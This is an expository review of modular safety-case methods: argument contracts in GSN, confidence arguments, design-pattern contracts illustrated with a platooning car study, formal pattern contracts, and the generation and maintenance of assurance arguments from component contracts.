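The argument for a whole aircraft is too large for one diagram, and several companies may contribute to it. A change to one part of the aircraft should not force all of them to revise the whole argument. The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of British aerospace companies formed in 1979, aimed to limit the cost of such changes by dividing safety cases into modules. In 2006 the Ministry of Defence funded it to develop a modular safety argument for an aircraft system. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* (2007), by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, reports what the group learned from using the modular notation that Kelly defined in 2001.

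Each argument module has an interface, which lists what it offers to other modules and what it needs from them. A public goal is a claim that the module's owner lets other modules use. An away goal refers to a public goal that is supported in another module. In one of Fenn and colleagues' diagrams, the top-level module contains the argument that a system is safe because each of its functions is safe. This reasoning works only if the functions are independent, so the strategy has an away goal that refers to a separate argument for independence. A supplier can protect trade secrets by publishing a module's interface without revealing its argument.

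The group found a trade-off in how many goals to make public. Having fewer public goals makes it easier for engineers to work out which other modules a change will affect, but leaves other projects less to reuse. Fenn and colleagues recommend that only a module's owner be able to make a goal public or private.

Each away goal names a particular goal in a particular module. If the aircraft gets a new computer with its own safety argument, somebody has to edit every module that refers to the old argument. The author could instead leave the goal undeveloped, but then a reader cannot tell whether another module supports it or the work is unfinished.

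### Argument contracts

An argument contract solves this by recording the connection outside the modules it joins. Kelly originally proposed a table that matched goals needing support with goals providing it. The working group found it hard to fit all the necessary information into the table, which had no place for the reasoning between the goals and did not appear in the GSN diagrams. The group therefore wrote each contract as a small, separate GSN module. The goal that needs support refers only to the contract, and the contract refers to the supporting goals. Engineers can then change the source of support without editing the module that relies on it.

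Fenn and colleagues give the example of several applications that share an aircraft computer. The applications' module needs support for the goal "Architecture prevents undesired communications between applications". The computer's module has a public goal about partitioning, which keeps programs apart. The contract connects the two goals with a strategy and a justification. But a context node lower in the computer's module restricts the partitioning argument to two partitions, p and q. If an application runs in a third partition, the argument doesn't cover it, even though the two goals still appear to match. The contract must therefore include both the context each goal inherits from above and any restriction in the argument beneath the supporting goal.

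The current SCSC standard has four checks for joining modules:

1. **Goals.** Engineers assess whether the public goals of one module fully or partly support the goal in the other.
2. **Context and assumptions.** They confirm that the goals are compatible in the conditions that apply to each. If one module needs a property to hold seven days a week and the other supports it only from Monday to Friday, the contract is invalid, however good the evidence for weekdays is.
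3. **References.** They confirm that every goal, solution or context cited from another module exists there.
4. **Sufficiency.** They confirm that the supporting goals together are at least as strong as the goal they support, and look for further support if they are not.

The second check is the hardest. Fenn and colleagues found that the contexts of independently written modules will almost never match word for word. For instance, the computer's module may refer to operating system modes that the people writing the applications' module know nothing about. The difference is harmless if both contexts can be true at once and the supporting goal holds in all the conditions covered by the goal it supports. The second requirement resembles the rule that a refined contract must accept every environment the original accepts, but here the conditions are usually written in ordinary language, so it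 can't be checked by calculation. SCSC suggests checklists of known errors, such as mismatched units, but warns of subtler ones, such as a processor in the test laboratory that runs at a different speed from the one in the product. Fenn and colleagues left the question of how to assess whether contexts are compatible for further work.

In the message-delay example from the previous section, the component contracts describe behaviour, and software can add up the guaranteed delays and compare the total with the limit. An argument contract is about claims and their support. It would connect the controller's goal that messages are at most 100 ms old to the goals about the radio and the filter, and justify why the evidence for those goals applies to this car. If engineers measured the radio's delay only on open roads but the controller's goal also covers tunnels, the component contracts still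 fit together but the argument contract is invalid.

Circular reliance between two component contracts is sometimes safe, but two GSN modules may support each other only through separate branches of the argument.

The working group later developed its method into a process called Modular Software Safety Case and tested it in large-scale trials. The process links argument modules to parts of the design by recording what each part guarantees and what that guarantee depends on. These records are similar to component contracts.

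### Safety arguments and confidence arguments

The completeness goal in the fuel example is about the quality of an analysis, not about fuel or valves. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose separating these two subjects. They argue that writers often mix the reasons why a system is safe with the reasons for trusting the argument, which makes the documents long, unfocused and hard to review. In their approach, the safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard, and a separate confidence argument explains why the safety argument should be trusted.

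An assurance claim point, drawn as a small black square, links the safety argument to the confidence argument. Authors can place one wherever the safety argument relies on an unproved step: from sub-goals to a goal, from evidence to a claim, or from a context node to the part of the argument it applies to. For each of these steps, the confidence argument must give reasons to accept it, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits, and show that those gaps are tolerable. A deficit may be tolerable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the safety argument depends little on that step.

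They illustrate this with a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument relies on the pump's design documents. One gap is that a word processor might have corrupted a document. They consider this tolerable because nobody has reported such a fault and tests of the finished pump would reveal the discrepancy. Another gap is that patients might alter the pump. Nobody has reported this either, and the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The lack of reports is weak evidence in both cases, since perhaps nobody looked, so the case for tolerating these gaps depends mostly on the tests and checks.

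The same method can also uncover a security problem. The pump's argument defines a "commanded" dose as one the patient requests, but some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the definition may be inadequate if it leaves unclear whether a dose that an attacker triggers counts as commanded.

A large safety argument may contain too many unproved steps for each to have its own confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues suggest starting with the steps that matter most for reducing risk. They keep the reasoning qualitative and leave numerical measures of confidence to others. They report that separating the confidence argument from the safety argument made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller, but they call this experience preliminary and give no measurements.

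SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) introduces assurance claim points and a notation for objections. A reviewer who notices the missing cut-off valve can add a goal that states the omission and draw a dashed arrow from that goal to the completeness goal. If the objection succeeds, a cross over the completeness goal marks it as defeated.

### A common format for assurance cases

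Organisations that use different notations need a common format to exchange their arguments. The Object Management Group, a software standards body, publishes one called the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), which defines the elements of an assurance case and the relations between them. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* translates a GSN goal into a Claim, a module into an ArgumentPackage and a contract module into an ArgumentPackageBinding. It translates a context node in one of two ways, depending on whether the node explains something or refers to a document, which removes part of the ambiguity that worried Rushby. To be valid GSN, an argument must use the right kinds of element and also follow additional rules, which SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) leaves to the GSN standard.

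## How a design pattern, its contract and its argument are joined

An argument pattern needs data to fill its placeholders, and in the fuel-control example an engineer had to compile that data by hand. Sljivo and colleagues take the data from the written description of a design pattern, to which they add a contract. Each time an engineer uses the design pattern, a program copies the relevant statements into a GSN argument. They developed the method in AMASS, a European research project that built an open set of tools for certifying critical systems.

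Other engineers had already stored arguments alongside designs. *Design Patterns to the rescue* (Khalil, 2018) describes an automotive library in which each safety mechanism comes with its requirements, its architecture and the skeleton of a GSN safety case. Khalil's template has a field for the situations in which a mechanism applies, but no separate fields for assumptions and guarantees. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) surveys two decades of research on design patterns and argument patterns for safety. The AMASS method also covers security patterns.

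### The extended template

The AMASS template has nine fields. Seven resemble those in earlier templates: the pattern's name, its other names, its context, the problem, the solution, the consequences of using it and advice on implementation. The two new fields, PatternAssumptions and PatternGuarantees, make up the pattern contract.

The older fields already contain some of this information. The context describes when a pattern applies, the solution may require certain parts to be separate, and the consequences include drawbacks as well as benefits. The template's writer must decide which of these statements every user has to prove, and put those in the contract. The contract is written in ordinary sentences, so no tool can warn the writer that one is missing.

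### From the library to a system

Two jobs come before any particular system. Engineers describe the design pattern in the template and store it in a library, and they write an argument pattern for a second library. The remaining steps belong to the system under development:

1. Engineers model the system's components and the connections between them.
2. They choose a design pattern by comparing its contract with the system's requirements.
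3. They fit the pattern into the model. A pattern consists of roles, such as "monitor", with inputs and outputs. A wizard in the modelling tool CHESS asks which component plays each role and creates a new component for any role left empty. The engineers then check that the system meets the pattern's assumptions and that its guarantees are strong enough.
4. A plug-in reads the model and writes one piece of argument for each use of a pattern. It puts these into the assurance case in OpenCert, an argument editor that follows the SACM format.

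CHESS records which component plays which role in a pattern. An engineer who wants to change a component can therefore look up the patterns, possibly several, that depend on it.

### The argument pattern

The argument pattern has four main branches, each of which supports a different part of the claim that the engineers were right to use the design pattern and used it correctly:

- Assumptions: the system meets the conditions in the pattern contract.
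- Rationale: the pattern suits the problem, and its side effects are acceptable in this system.
- Implementation: the engineers built the pattern as its template prescribes.
- Guarantees: what the pattern delivers satisfies the relevant requirements.

The rationale branch contains a GSN choice. If the template lists the engineers' problem, they can point to the match. Otherwise, they must argue separately that the pattern solves it. The guarantees branch must also cover requirements that the pattern might harm. For example, voting between several versions of a program takes time, so the engineers must show that the system still meets its deadlines.

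For the throttle monitor from the first section, the rationale branch would cover the danger of losing power after take-off. The assumptions branch would cover the shared processor only if the template's author had listed independence as an assumption.

A confidence goal also addresses whether the pattern contract is complete. Sljivo and colleagues suggest supporting this goal with evidence of where the pattern has been used before and how similar those settings were to the present one.

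### The platooning case

Sljivo and colleagues tried the method on a fleet of autonomous model cars that sense their surroundings with cameras and ultrasonic sensors and exchange messages over Wi-Fi. The cars have several modes, the lowest of which is manual driving. In adaptive cruise control (ACC), a car keeps its distance using only its own sensors. In cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), it also receives data by radio from the car ahead. In platoon mode, it receives data from the leader of the line as well.

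The hazard, H1, is inadequate control of speed and distance that leads to a rear-end collision. The safety goal derived from it, SG1, is that sudden braking by the car ahead shall not reduce the gap to less than 2 m. Sljivo and colleagues use two functional safety requirements to achieve it:

- FSR1: the car shall keep a safe distance by monitoring the system and its surroundings and selecting platoon, CACC, ACC or manual mode accordingly.
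- FSR2: messages between cars shall be encrypted, so that unauthorised messages do not reach the CACC control software.

They derive these requirements from the hazard, following ISO 26262, but note that the standard does not directly apply to a group of cooperating vehicles.

### The Monitor-Actuator pattern

For FSR1 they chose the Monitor-Actuator pattern, which Armoush (2010) analyses in detail in *Design Patterns for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*. This is the pattern behind the throttle monitor. An actuation channel does everything from reading the input to moving the actuator, and a monitoring channel forces that channel into a safe state if the result differs from the expected value. The pattern requires a system that can do without the function for a while.

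A car in a platoon cannot simply switch off its cruise control at speed. Sljivo and colleagues therefore apply the pattern to each mode separately and treat a lower mode as the safe state. No single mode needs high availability, because the car can continue in another.

The pattern sits inside the CACC manager, the part of the control software that issues the speed command. The state manager acts as the monitor. It analyses the sensor and radio data and, if it detects a failure, signals to the controller which mode to enter. The controller acts as the actuation channel.

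The template gives the pattern three guarantees: the monitor does not affect the actuation channel's execution time, the pattern does not make the system more reliable, and it improves safety by an amount called the relative safety integrity improvement (RSI). The second and third guarantees are consistent because a monitor turns some dangerous failures into safe ones but doesn't prevent failures.

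Armoush derives the RSI as follows. Let R be the probability that the actuation channel works throughout a given period. Without a monitor, he counts every failure as unsafe, so the probability of an unsafe failure is 1 − R. With a monitor, a failure becomes safe if the monitoring channel is working, which has probability R_MC, and detects the failure, which has probability C_MC. The probability of an unsafe failure falls to

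(1 − R)(1 − R_MC × C_MC)

The RSI is the fraction of the original probability that the monitor has removed:

RSI = R_MC × C_MC × 100%

*Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2022) cites an estimate of about 95% for the detection probability of monitors that check whether a value is plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor has a reliability of 0.99 and the actuation channel 0.999. The RSI is then 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94%. The actuation channel fails about 100 times in 100,000 periods of operation, and the monitor reduces the number of unsafe failures from about 100 to about 6.

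Sljivo and colleagues reproduce the formula but mistakenly define R_MC as the reliability of the monitored channel, whereas Armoush means the monitoring channel. If the monitoring channel's reliability were 0.6, the correct RSI would be 57%, but an engineer who followed the printed definition would use the monitored channel's 0.999 and get 95%.

### The Security Gateway pattern

The pattern chosen for FSR2 is the Security Gateway, also known as a firewall. It is taken from *Systematic Pattern Approach for Safety and Security Co-engineering in the Automotive Domain* (Amorim, Martin and colleagues, 2017), which had already combined it with a Monitor-Actuator pattern in the charging system of a hybrid car. Every message between an internal network and the outside world passes through the gateway, which applies a set of rules that determine which messages may continue.

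The gateway's contract has one assumption, that incoming messages can be inspected. The guarantee is that the gateway can detect intrusion attempts and grant, reject, discard or modify a message.

The gateway belongs at a higher level of the design than the monitor. Sljivo and colleagues place it between the car's wireless adapter and the entire CACC software, so that all radio traffic for the CACC and platoon modes passes through it. The car's front distance sensor and its other systems have their own connections to the CACC software.

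### The argument for the two patterns

The plug-in generates a piece of argument for each pattern from the template and the model. Sljivo and colleagues discuss the four branches as follows:

| Branch | Monitor-Actuator | Security Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The template lists none, so there is nothing to show | The cars encrypt their messages and have compatible gateways |
| Rationale | No single mode needs high availability, and the monitor does not disturb normal operation | The pattern addresses injected messages, and its delay is acceptable if the car still meets its timing requirements |
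| Implementation | The components fit the pattern, and both use the same sensor data | The gateway does not alter messages and is fast enough |
| Guarantees | Integrity and availability are adequate for the hazard | Accepting or rejecting messages satisfies FSR2 |

The table contains both results and work still to do. For example, the problem in each template has been compared with the problem in the car, but the gateway's delay has not been measured and no RSI has been calculated for the monitor. The generated argument shows where the missing evidence belongs.

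### Independence and the shared sensors

The assumptions field of the Monitor-Actuator template contains only a dash. Sljivo and colleagues take this to mean that the pattern has no particular requirements for the system, and leave the assumptions branch undeveloped. In a contract, an empty assumption means the guarantees hold in every environment.

The same template contradicts this. Its solution field requires two independent channels, so that a fault in one does not affect the other. According to its implementation field, the monitor usually has its own sensors, and sharing sensors introduces a common mode failure, a single fault that defeats both channels. In the case study, the monitor and the controller use the same sensors. In the implementation branch, Sljivo and colleagues note only that the two components' specifications will therefore refer to the same variables, and do not argue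 that the common mode failure is acceptable.

The RSI guarantee depends on this independence, because Armoush multiplies the probability of a failure in the actuation channel by the probability that the monitor works and detects it. In the example above, suppose 20 of the 100 failures come from a shared sensor whose false readings appear plausible in both channels. The monitor misses all 20 and detects about 75 of the other 80. About 25 unsafe failures remain instead of 6, so the RSI falls from 94% to 75%.

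An engineer could account for the shared sensor by using a lower value of C_MC. But the value would then depend on this car's wiring, so the engineer could not reuse it with the pattern in another car.

The case study's design has some protection against a bad sensor. In CACC mode, the state manager could compare the car's own distance readings with the speed and position that the car ahead reports. It can't make that comparison when the radio link fails, which is also when the car has to rely on its own sensors alone.

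Separate sensors alone would not be enough. The state manager and the controller are parts of the same software subsystem, and the argument contains no evidence that one would keep running if the other crashed or overwrote its memory. DO-178B explicitly allows reliance on a monitor only if the failure that causes the hazard cannot also disable the monitor.

The pattern's monitor and the state manager also check different things. In Armoush's version, the monitor has sensors on the actuator and compares what the actuator did with what it was supposed to do. The state manager, as Sljivo and colleagues describe it, analyses the incoming data. This is a reasonable way to select a mode, which is what FSR1 requires. But if a programming error made the controller accelerate in response to correct data, checking the data would not reveal the error. The RSI guarantee covers failures of the actuation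 channel, so it does not apply to a monitor that does not check the channel's output.

Finally, a broken monitor may go unnoticed because the car still drives normally. The template calls for periodic maintenance checks or built-in tests, and Armoush adds that the interval between tests must be shorter than the monitor's mean time between failures. This condition is missing from the contract too.

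### Encryption and the gateway's keys

FSR2 requires encryption, and Sljivo and colleagues match it to the gateway's ability to accept or reject messages. Yet they say that engineers can use the gateway only if communication between the cars is encrypted. The gateway therefore depends on the encryption that FSR2 requires. Something else in each car has to encrypt the messages, and neither pattern provides it.

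The wording of FSR2 adds to the difficulty because it relies on encryption to keep out messages from unauthorised senders, while encryption mainly keeps the contents secret. The cars need authentication, such as a digital signature, to establish who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. A design could encrypt messages as FSR2 requires and still accept some from unauthorised senders.

Encryption also conflicts with the gateway's only listed assumption unless the gateway has the keys. If only the CACC software can decrypt a message, the gateway can check only outward features such as the sender's address or the message's size. If the gateway decrypts messages, it can inspect their contents, but it must also protect the keys, and its connection to the CACC software needs separate protection. Amorim and colleagues mention that a gateway can also act as an endpoint for secure communication,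 which would resolve the conflict, but the AMASS template omits this role.

The gateway's guarantee is vague as well. It covers the gateway's ability to make a decision, not whether the decision is right, and it does not specify which intrusion attempts the gateway detects. A gateway that accepted every forged message could arguably satisfy the first part. One of the permitted decisions is to modify a message, but the implementation branch is supposed to show that the gateway never changes a message's contents.

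Sljivo and colleagues give an example of a more specific contract. A certification profile for industrial firewalls assumes that administrators are competent, trained and trustworthy, and guarantees that nobody can replay old messages. They suggest that their template could hold such statements, but they do not add similar ones for the gateway in the car.

### Timing and the 2 m gap

Neither pattern contract contains a time limit, though SG1 depends on how quickly the car reacts. As an example with invented figures, suppose two cars with equally good brakes are travelling at 20 m/s, 5 m apart. If the second car starts to brake t seconds after the first, it travels 20t metres further before stopping, so the final gap is 5 − 20t metres. To keep the gap at 2 m or more, t can be at most 0.15 seconds, which has to cover the combined delays of the radio, gateway, controller and brakes. If the radio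 fails just as the first car brakes, the monitor also has to detect the failure and change mode within that time.

Amorim and colleagues used a hazard and operability study to examine how the gateway affects timing in their charging system. This kind of study asks what would happen if a function were missing, late, too high or too low. They found that the gateway might block the command to stop charging, or delay it so that the battery charged for a few hundred milliseconds too long. They judged the delay harmless for a battery, but the same delay would exceed the whole allowance in the platooning example.

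Sljivo and colleagues list latency among the gateway's consequences and say that it must not violate the timing requirements. A contract could express this as a guarantee that each accepted message leaves the gateway within, say, 10 ms. Engineers could then add up the delays, as in the message-delay example in the second section.

The argument also has to cover the change from one mode to another. In Medawar and colleagues' platoon, a truck that loses its radio link at a gap of 5 m falls back to a mode that requires 20 m, so the argument has to show that the truck is safe while it opens the gap. The last fallback, manual driving, also depends on a driver paying attention.

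### Conditions missing from the contracts

Most of the conditions that the two patterns depend on appear in the case study, but not in the contracts, which are the source for the assumptions branch.

| Condition | Where Sljivo and colleagues mention it | In the pattern contract? |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor and actuation channel are independent | Solution field | No |
| They have separate sensors, or a common mode failure is acceptable | Implementation field | No |
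| Tests find a broken monitor in time | Implementation field | No |
| The gateway can inspect incoming messages | Assumptions field | Yes |
| The cars encrypt their messages | Discussion of the argument | No |
| The cars have compatible gateways | Discussion of the argument | No |
| The gateway's delay is short enough | Consequences field and discussion | No |

This is largely a weakness of these two templates, and a more careful author could correct it without changing the method. If the Monitor-Actuator contract listed independence as an assumption, the program could turn it into a goal, and the shared sensors would count against that goal. The template also helps a reviewer find the omission, because a reviewer who sees a dash in the assumptions field can check whether there really are none. But the method does not protect against the mistake, and a program that copies an incomplete contract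 produces an incomplete argument that looks finished, like the fuel-control argument without its cut-off valve.

Gateway compatibility is harder to verify. An engineer can inspect the sensors in their own car, but every car that might join the platoon must have a compatible gateway, including cars from other manufacturers, so the engineer cannot verify this from a model of a single car.

The two patterns also affect each other. When the gateway rejects a message, the monitor may treat the message as lost and select a lower mode, which is probably right if the rejection was correct. If the gateway's rules are wrong, the car could keep leaving the platoon for no reason. The plug-in generates a separate piece of argument for each pattern, so somebody has to add the argument about their combination. Sljivo and colleagues leave automatic detection of conflicts between patterns to future work.

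### Limits that Sljivo and colleagues acknowledge

People have to check the pattern contracts by hand, which is the main practical limit. CHESS can check formal component contracts through OCRA, but it accepts only informal contracts for patterns. Sljivo and colleagues found informal contracts useful in the case study and expect formal ones to bring greater benefits. They are not sure whether OCRA's language, Othello, can express everything a pattern contract needs. A requirement such as "sufficiently independent" is much harder to state formally than a time limit, which should be easy.

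The method includes a library of argument patterns, but the software does not yet implement it. The developers hard-coded one argument pattern for design patterns and another for component contracts, and users cannot add more or choose between them.

Sljivo and colleagues left the goals about implementation out of their study. They did not fully develop the confidence goal because it depends on how the implemented pattern behaves in its new setting. Since a contract can never cover every possible environment, a good part of the argument would have to rest on this goal.

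Sljivo and colleagues ran the case study to find out whether the method is feasible for more than one kind of pattern, particularly for security as well as safety. It succeeded in that the same template and program handled both. The study involved one system, and they do not compare the generated arguments with ones handwritten by engineers or report how many errors reviewers found in either. They compare the method's features with those of eight earlier works and find that only theirs generates pieces of argument from applied patterns. The eight do not include Khalil's library, which has ready-made safety case skeletons.

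### Pattern descriptions that software can read

Dantas and Nigam replace most of the prose in a pattern description with terms from a fixed vocabulary. An engineer describes the system and its possible failures in the same vocabulary, and a logic program works out which patterns would help. They tried this method on a car's headlamp system, an example from the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO 21434. The program recommended a Monitor-Actuator pattern for the camera that detects oncoming cars. For the unit that switches the lamps on, whose failure is more dangerous, it recommended two pairs of redundant components with a fault detector for each pair.

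The program also lists assumptions each time it applies a pattern. For the redundant pairs, these are independent designs, separate hardware and verified fault detectors. For the Monitor-Actuator pattern, the only assumption listed is a verified monitor. Dantas and Nigam say their lists are not comprehensive, but the example shows that a machine-readable template can have the same omission as a prose one. Their vocabulary names properties such as "independent" without defining them in terms of behaviour, so an engineer can use the list as a reminder to establish independence, but the program cannot prove it.

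They consider the Monitor-Actuator pattern suitable only for hazards at the two lower automotive integrity levels, A and B, because its monitor misses some failures. Sljivo and colleagues don't assign a level to hazard H1. A rear-end collision at motorway speed can kill, and a driver who has handed over control may be unable to prevent it, so a full-size car might well need a stronger pattern.

### Formal contracts for patterns

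A group led by Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft electronics, went further by giving patterns contracts that software can check. *Cyber-Resilient Architecture Patterns* (Cofer, 2019), an early presentation, describes a library of architectural changes, each of which automatically adds contracts and assurance claims. Cofer argues that security requirements often need formal proof because they state what a system must not do, which testing cannot establish.

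Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, describe the resulting set of tools, BriefCASE. They demonstrate it on an unmanned surveillance aircraft that receives commands from a ground station. One of the requirements is that certain components receive only well-formed messages, so an engineer chooses the filter pattern. BriefCASE then helps to carry out these steps:

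1. It inserts a filter into the model, connects it to the right components and attaches a contract. The filter assumes nothing about its input and guarantees that every message it passes on is well formed.
2. AGREE, the contract checker introduced in the second section, tests whether the contracts of all the components fit together and imply the contract of the whole system.
3. Another tool generates the filter's code from the contract and proves that the compiled program does what the contract requires.
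4. BriefCASE adds the pattern's argument to the assurance case, which complies with GSN.

The argument has four sub-goals: the filter's code meets its contract, the filter is still connected in the right place, no message can reach its destination by another route, and AGREE has verified the contract. The second and third sub-goals concern the filter's position in the system, which a contract for the filter alone would not cover. In the platooning case, a similar goal would be to show that no radio message can reach the CACC software without passing through the gateway.

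An empty assumption suits the filter, because the filter has to cope with any message an attacker might send. However, the filter would be useless if another program could alter its memory. Cofer and colleagues therefore run the components on seL4, a small operating system core with a mathematical proof that programs can interact only through the permitted channels. The Monitor-Actuator argument lacks this kind of evidence for independence, although such evidence would not help with a shared sensor.

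The group's engineers also used BriefCASE to connect wireless tablets to the electronics of a military helicopter, the CH-47F. The gateway could not inspect encrypted messages, so the engineers added proxy components that let it see the contents. They wrote the code for these by hand because the tools could not generate it. They also initially underestimated the processing time for the more complex monitors and had to make the monitors faster. The seL4 proofs did not yet cover the helicopter's processor, though Cofer and colleagues expected only minor differences from the existing proofs.

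*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) defines a logic for proving properties of patterns that take control away from a faulty component. It applies the logic to the simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more capable one can no longer be relied on to keep the car safe. The trusted controller goes on driving, unlike the monitor in a Monitor-Actuator pattern, which only stops the main channel.

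Formal contracts make the assumptions and guarantees branches much easier to check, and generated code can settle much of the implementation branch. The rationale branch still depends on judgement. A filter that provably passes only well-formed messages will also pass a well-formed order to fly into a forbidden area, so the surveillance aircraft has a separate monitor for flight plans that enter such areas.

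## How arguments are generated from contracts and kept up to date

The AMASS tool generates a piece of argument each time an engineer applies a design pattern. A program can also generate arguments for finished components, whose contracts describe actual behaviour and come with evidence. *Generation of Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Safety Contracts* (Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2014) set out rules for this, which Sljivo later developed into an algorithm.

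The rules depend on keeping contracts separate from requirements. A requirement is what one system needs from a component, while a contract describes what the component does. For example, one requirement in a truck's fuel gauge is that the estimator sends a valid fuel level within 2 seconds of start-up. The contract should give the time the estimator actually takes, so that engineers can compare that time with the limit in any other truck.

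### From a contract to GSN nodes

Sljivo's main case study is a wheel loader, a construction vehicle with a lifting arm that can move to a stored position by itself. One contract for this function assumes that the vehicle's builder has set a speed limit between 0 and 20 km/h. It guarantees that automatic positioning is off whenever the ground speed is above that limit. The algorithm turns the contract into these nodes:

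| Part of the contract | GSN node | Content in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Goal | The contract holds with sufficient confidence |
| Description in plain words | Context | Above the limit, automatic positioning is off |
| Link to a requirement | Context | The contract formalises the requirement for a safe state at high speed |
| Assumption | Goal, with an away goal beneath it | The limit is between 0 and 20 km/h, as another contract guarantees |
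| Evidence | Goal, with a solution beneath it | Unit test results support the contract's completeness |

If a component has parts, the program adds a goal that the parts' contracts refine the component's contract. A separate argument covers the requirement. Its first goal is that the contract holds, and this goal refers to the nodes above. Its second goal is that the contract expresses the requirement correctly, and the solution for this goal is an inspection report.

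Sljivo and colleagues sort the evidence into three kinds: completeness (the contract captures every property that matters), correctness (the contract matches the requirement) and consistency (the contracts don't contradict one another). If one kind is missing, the program leaves the goal undeveloped so that a reviewer can see the gap. The 2014 rules create a goal for each contract that supports an assumption, so an assumption that no contract supports gets no goal. The later algorithm goes through the assumptions instead of the contracts.

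The wheel-loader argument has two weaknesses that the algorithm cannot detect. First, it uses unit tests as evidence that the contract is complete, but tests of a component mainly show whether its code satisfies the contract and can hardly show that the contract omits nothing. The argument pattern has no separate goal for the code. Second, "ground speed" in the contract is the value the component receives from a sensor. If the sensor reports 8 km/h when the vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h, the arm can move without violating the contract. Another contract requires the function to be switched off for readings outside 0 to 200 km/h, but this does not help with a plausible wrong reading. The requirement is about the vehicle's real speed, so somebody has to notice the difference during the inspection.

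### One component in two vehicles

The program always generates an argument for the strong contracts, because every vehicle must meet their assumptions. It generates one for a weak contract only if the contract applies in the current vehicle and supports one of its requirements. Sljivo tries this with two wheel loaders. The larger works on closed sites and has a slow arm, while the smaller often works outside construction sites and its arm rises twice as fast.

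The argument for the strong contracts has the same structure in both loaders, although the speed limit is 20 km/h in the large one and 10 km/h in the small one. The rest of the argument differs. In the small loader, the arm must stop within 0.04 radians of the stored position. A weak contract supports this requirement if the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians and the hydraulics to 0.01, and if the stored position is free of errors. The component's own command can add another 0.01, which brings the total error to 0.04. The small loader meets these assumptions with a better sensor and an error-detecting code. The large loader doesn't meet them, but its tasks need less precision, so the requirement is not relevant to safety there. The finished argument covers six requirements for the small loader and four for the large one.

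This test favours reuse because Sljivo defined the two vehicles at the same time as the component. Sljivo admits that assumptions made in advance might not match a real customer's system as well.

Some of the wheel loader's contracts come from a failure analysis, an approach that Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues (2016) develop further. The analysis records whether each component creates, passes on, changes or stops a failure, and engineers translate the results into contracts. One such contract guarantees that the hydraulic command has no wrong value as long as neither the angle sensor nor the stored position has one. In *Building Multiple-Viewpoint Assurance Cases Using Assumption/Guarantee Contracts*, Sljivo and Gallina extend the use of contracts to building separate assurance cases for safety, security and other concerns.

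Critics often object that generated arguments discourage critical thinking. Sljivo replies that the engineer who writes the contract and attaches the evidence now does that thinking, and that the safety engineer still has to review both. He regards the generated text as a skeleton that people must adapt by hand. This division of labour works only if the reviewer doesn't assume that a well-formed argument has already been reviewed, which is harder when a program has filled in every node.

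### Finding what a change affects

A safety case goes out of date when the system changes. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) uses contracts to identify which parts of the case a change affects, keep their number small and reduce the work of making them valid again. Jaradat calls the results promising but preliminary.

The fuel gauge can show how the tracing works. The estimator's weak contract guarantees a fuel level within 1% of the true one, which comfortably meets a requirement of 5%. It assumes that either the tank sensor is accurate to 10% or the reported fuel consumption is accurate to 1%, with further conditions on each. The engine management system guarantees consumption figures accurate to 0.4%. Suppose its supplier changes the software:

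- **The new figure is 0.8%.** The estimator's assumption still holds. Engineers need new evidence for the engine management system, but the estimator's part of the argument stands.
- **The new figure is 1.5%.** The assumption about consumption fails. The estimator's guarantee survives if the tank sensor is accurate enough, but the argument must now refer to the evidence for that sensor.
- **The new figure is 1.5% and the tank sensor is also too inaccurate.** The guarantee no longer applies, and the goal for the 5% requirement loses its support. The estimator may still be accurate to 5%, but engineers need a new analysis to find out.

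Jaradat and Bate (2015), in *Deriving Hierarchical Safety Contracts*, consider it difficult to list every change that might happen, and easier to measure in advance how much change each component can tolerate. They apply sensitivity analysis to a fault tree and derive contracts from the result. As an example with invented figures, suppose a system may fail at most 10 times in a million hours, and fails if either of its two parts fails. If the parts fail 2 and 3 times in that period, the first could deteriorate to 7 failures or the second to 8 before the system exceeded its limit. But the parts share this margin, so if they deteriorated to 6 and 7, the total of 13 would exceed the limit even though each part was within its own allowance.

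Tracing follows only the dependencies that someone has written down. Sljivo mentions that the shape of a fuel tank affects the choice of filtering algorithm and its settings, but the estimator's contract refers only to the tank's size and a sensor parameter. Unless that parameter reflects the shape, a new tank of the same size would violate none of the listed assumptions, so the search would find nothing to revise. Contracts are never complete, so some claims may be affected even when the search finds none.

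Evidence can also become outdated while the numbers in a contract stay the same. The evidence for the estimator is a simulation, which provides little evidence about later versions of the code. Sljivo therefore recommends that engineers reassess all of a component's contracts whenever they modify the component. If they only add an assumption to a contract, they can limit the review to contracts about the same type of behaviour, such as timing. Jaradat also compares contract thresholds with operational data, which can reveal a false assumption even when nobody has changed the design.

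### Arguments built from a system model

Another approach starts from a model of the whole system. Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues demonstrated it in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) on DeepNNCar, a small remote-control car with a camera, a laser scanner and a neural network. The claim was that the car's automatic emergency braking keeps it a safe distance behind the car ahead.

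Engineers write the top claim and compile a table of evidence for the components. The method then repeats three operations. "Seal" closes a goal if the table has sufficient evidence for it. Otherwise, "Expand" uses the system model to find the functions the goal depends on and replaces the goal with goals for those functions. "Link" reuses completed branches. For the braking system, every branch ended in evidence after six rounds. Much of the automation was still only planned in 2020. People had to connect each piece of evidence to a component, decide whether it was sufficient and assign the confidence scores.

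The example also contains two faulty inferences. The goal that the car detects obstacles expands into a goal about the camera, and evidence that the camera works then closes the branch. A working camera is necessary for detection but does not show that the neural network recognises what is in the picture.

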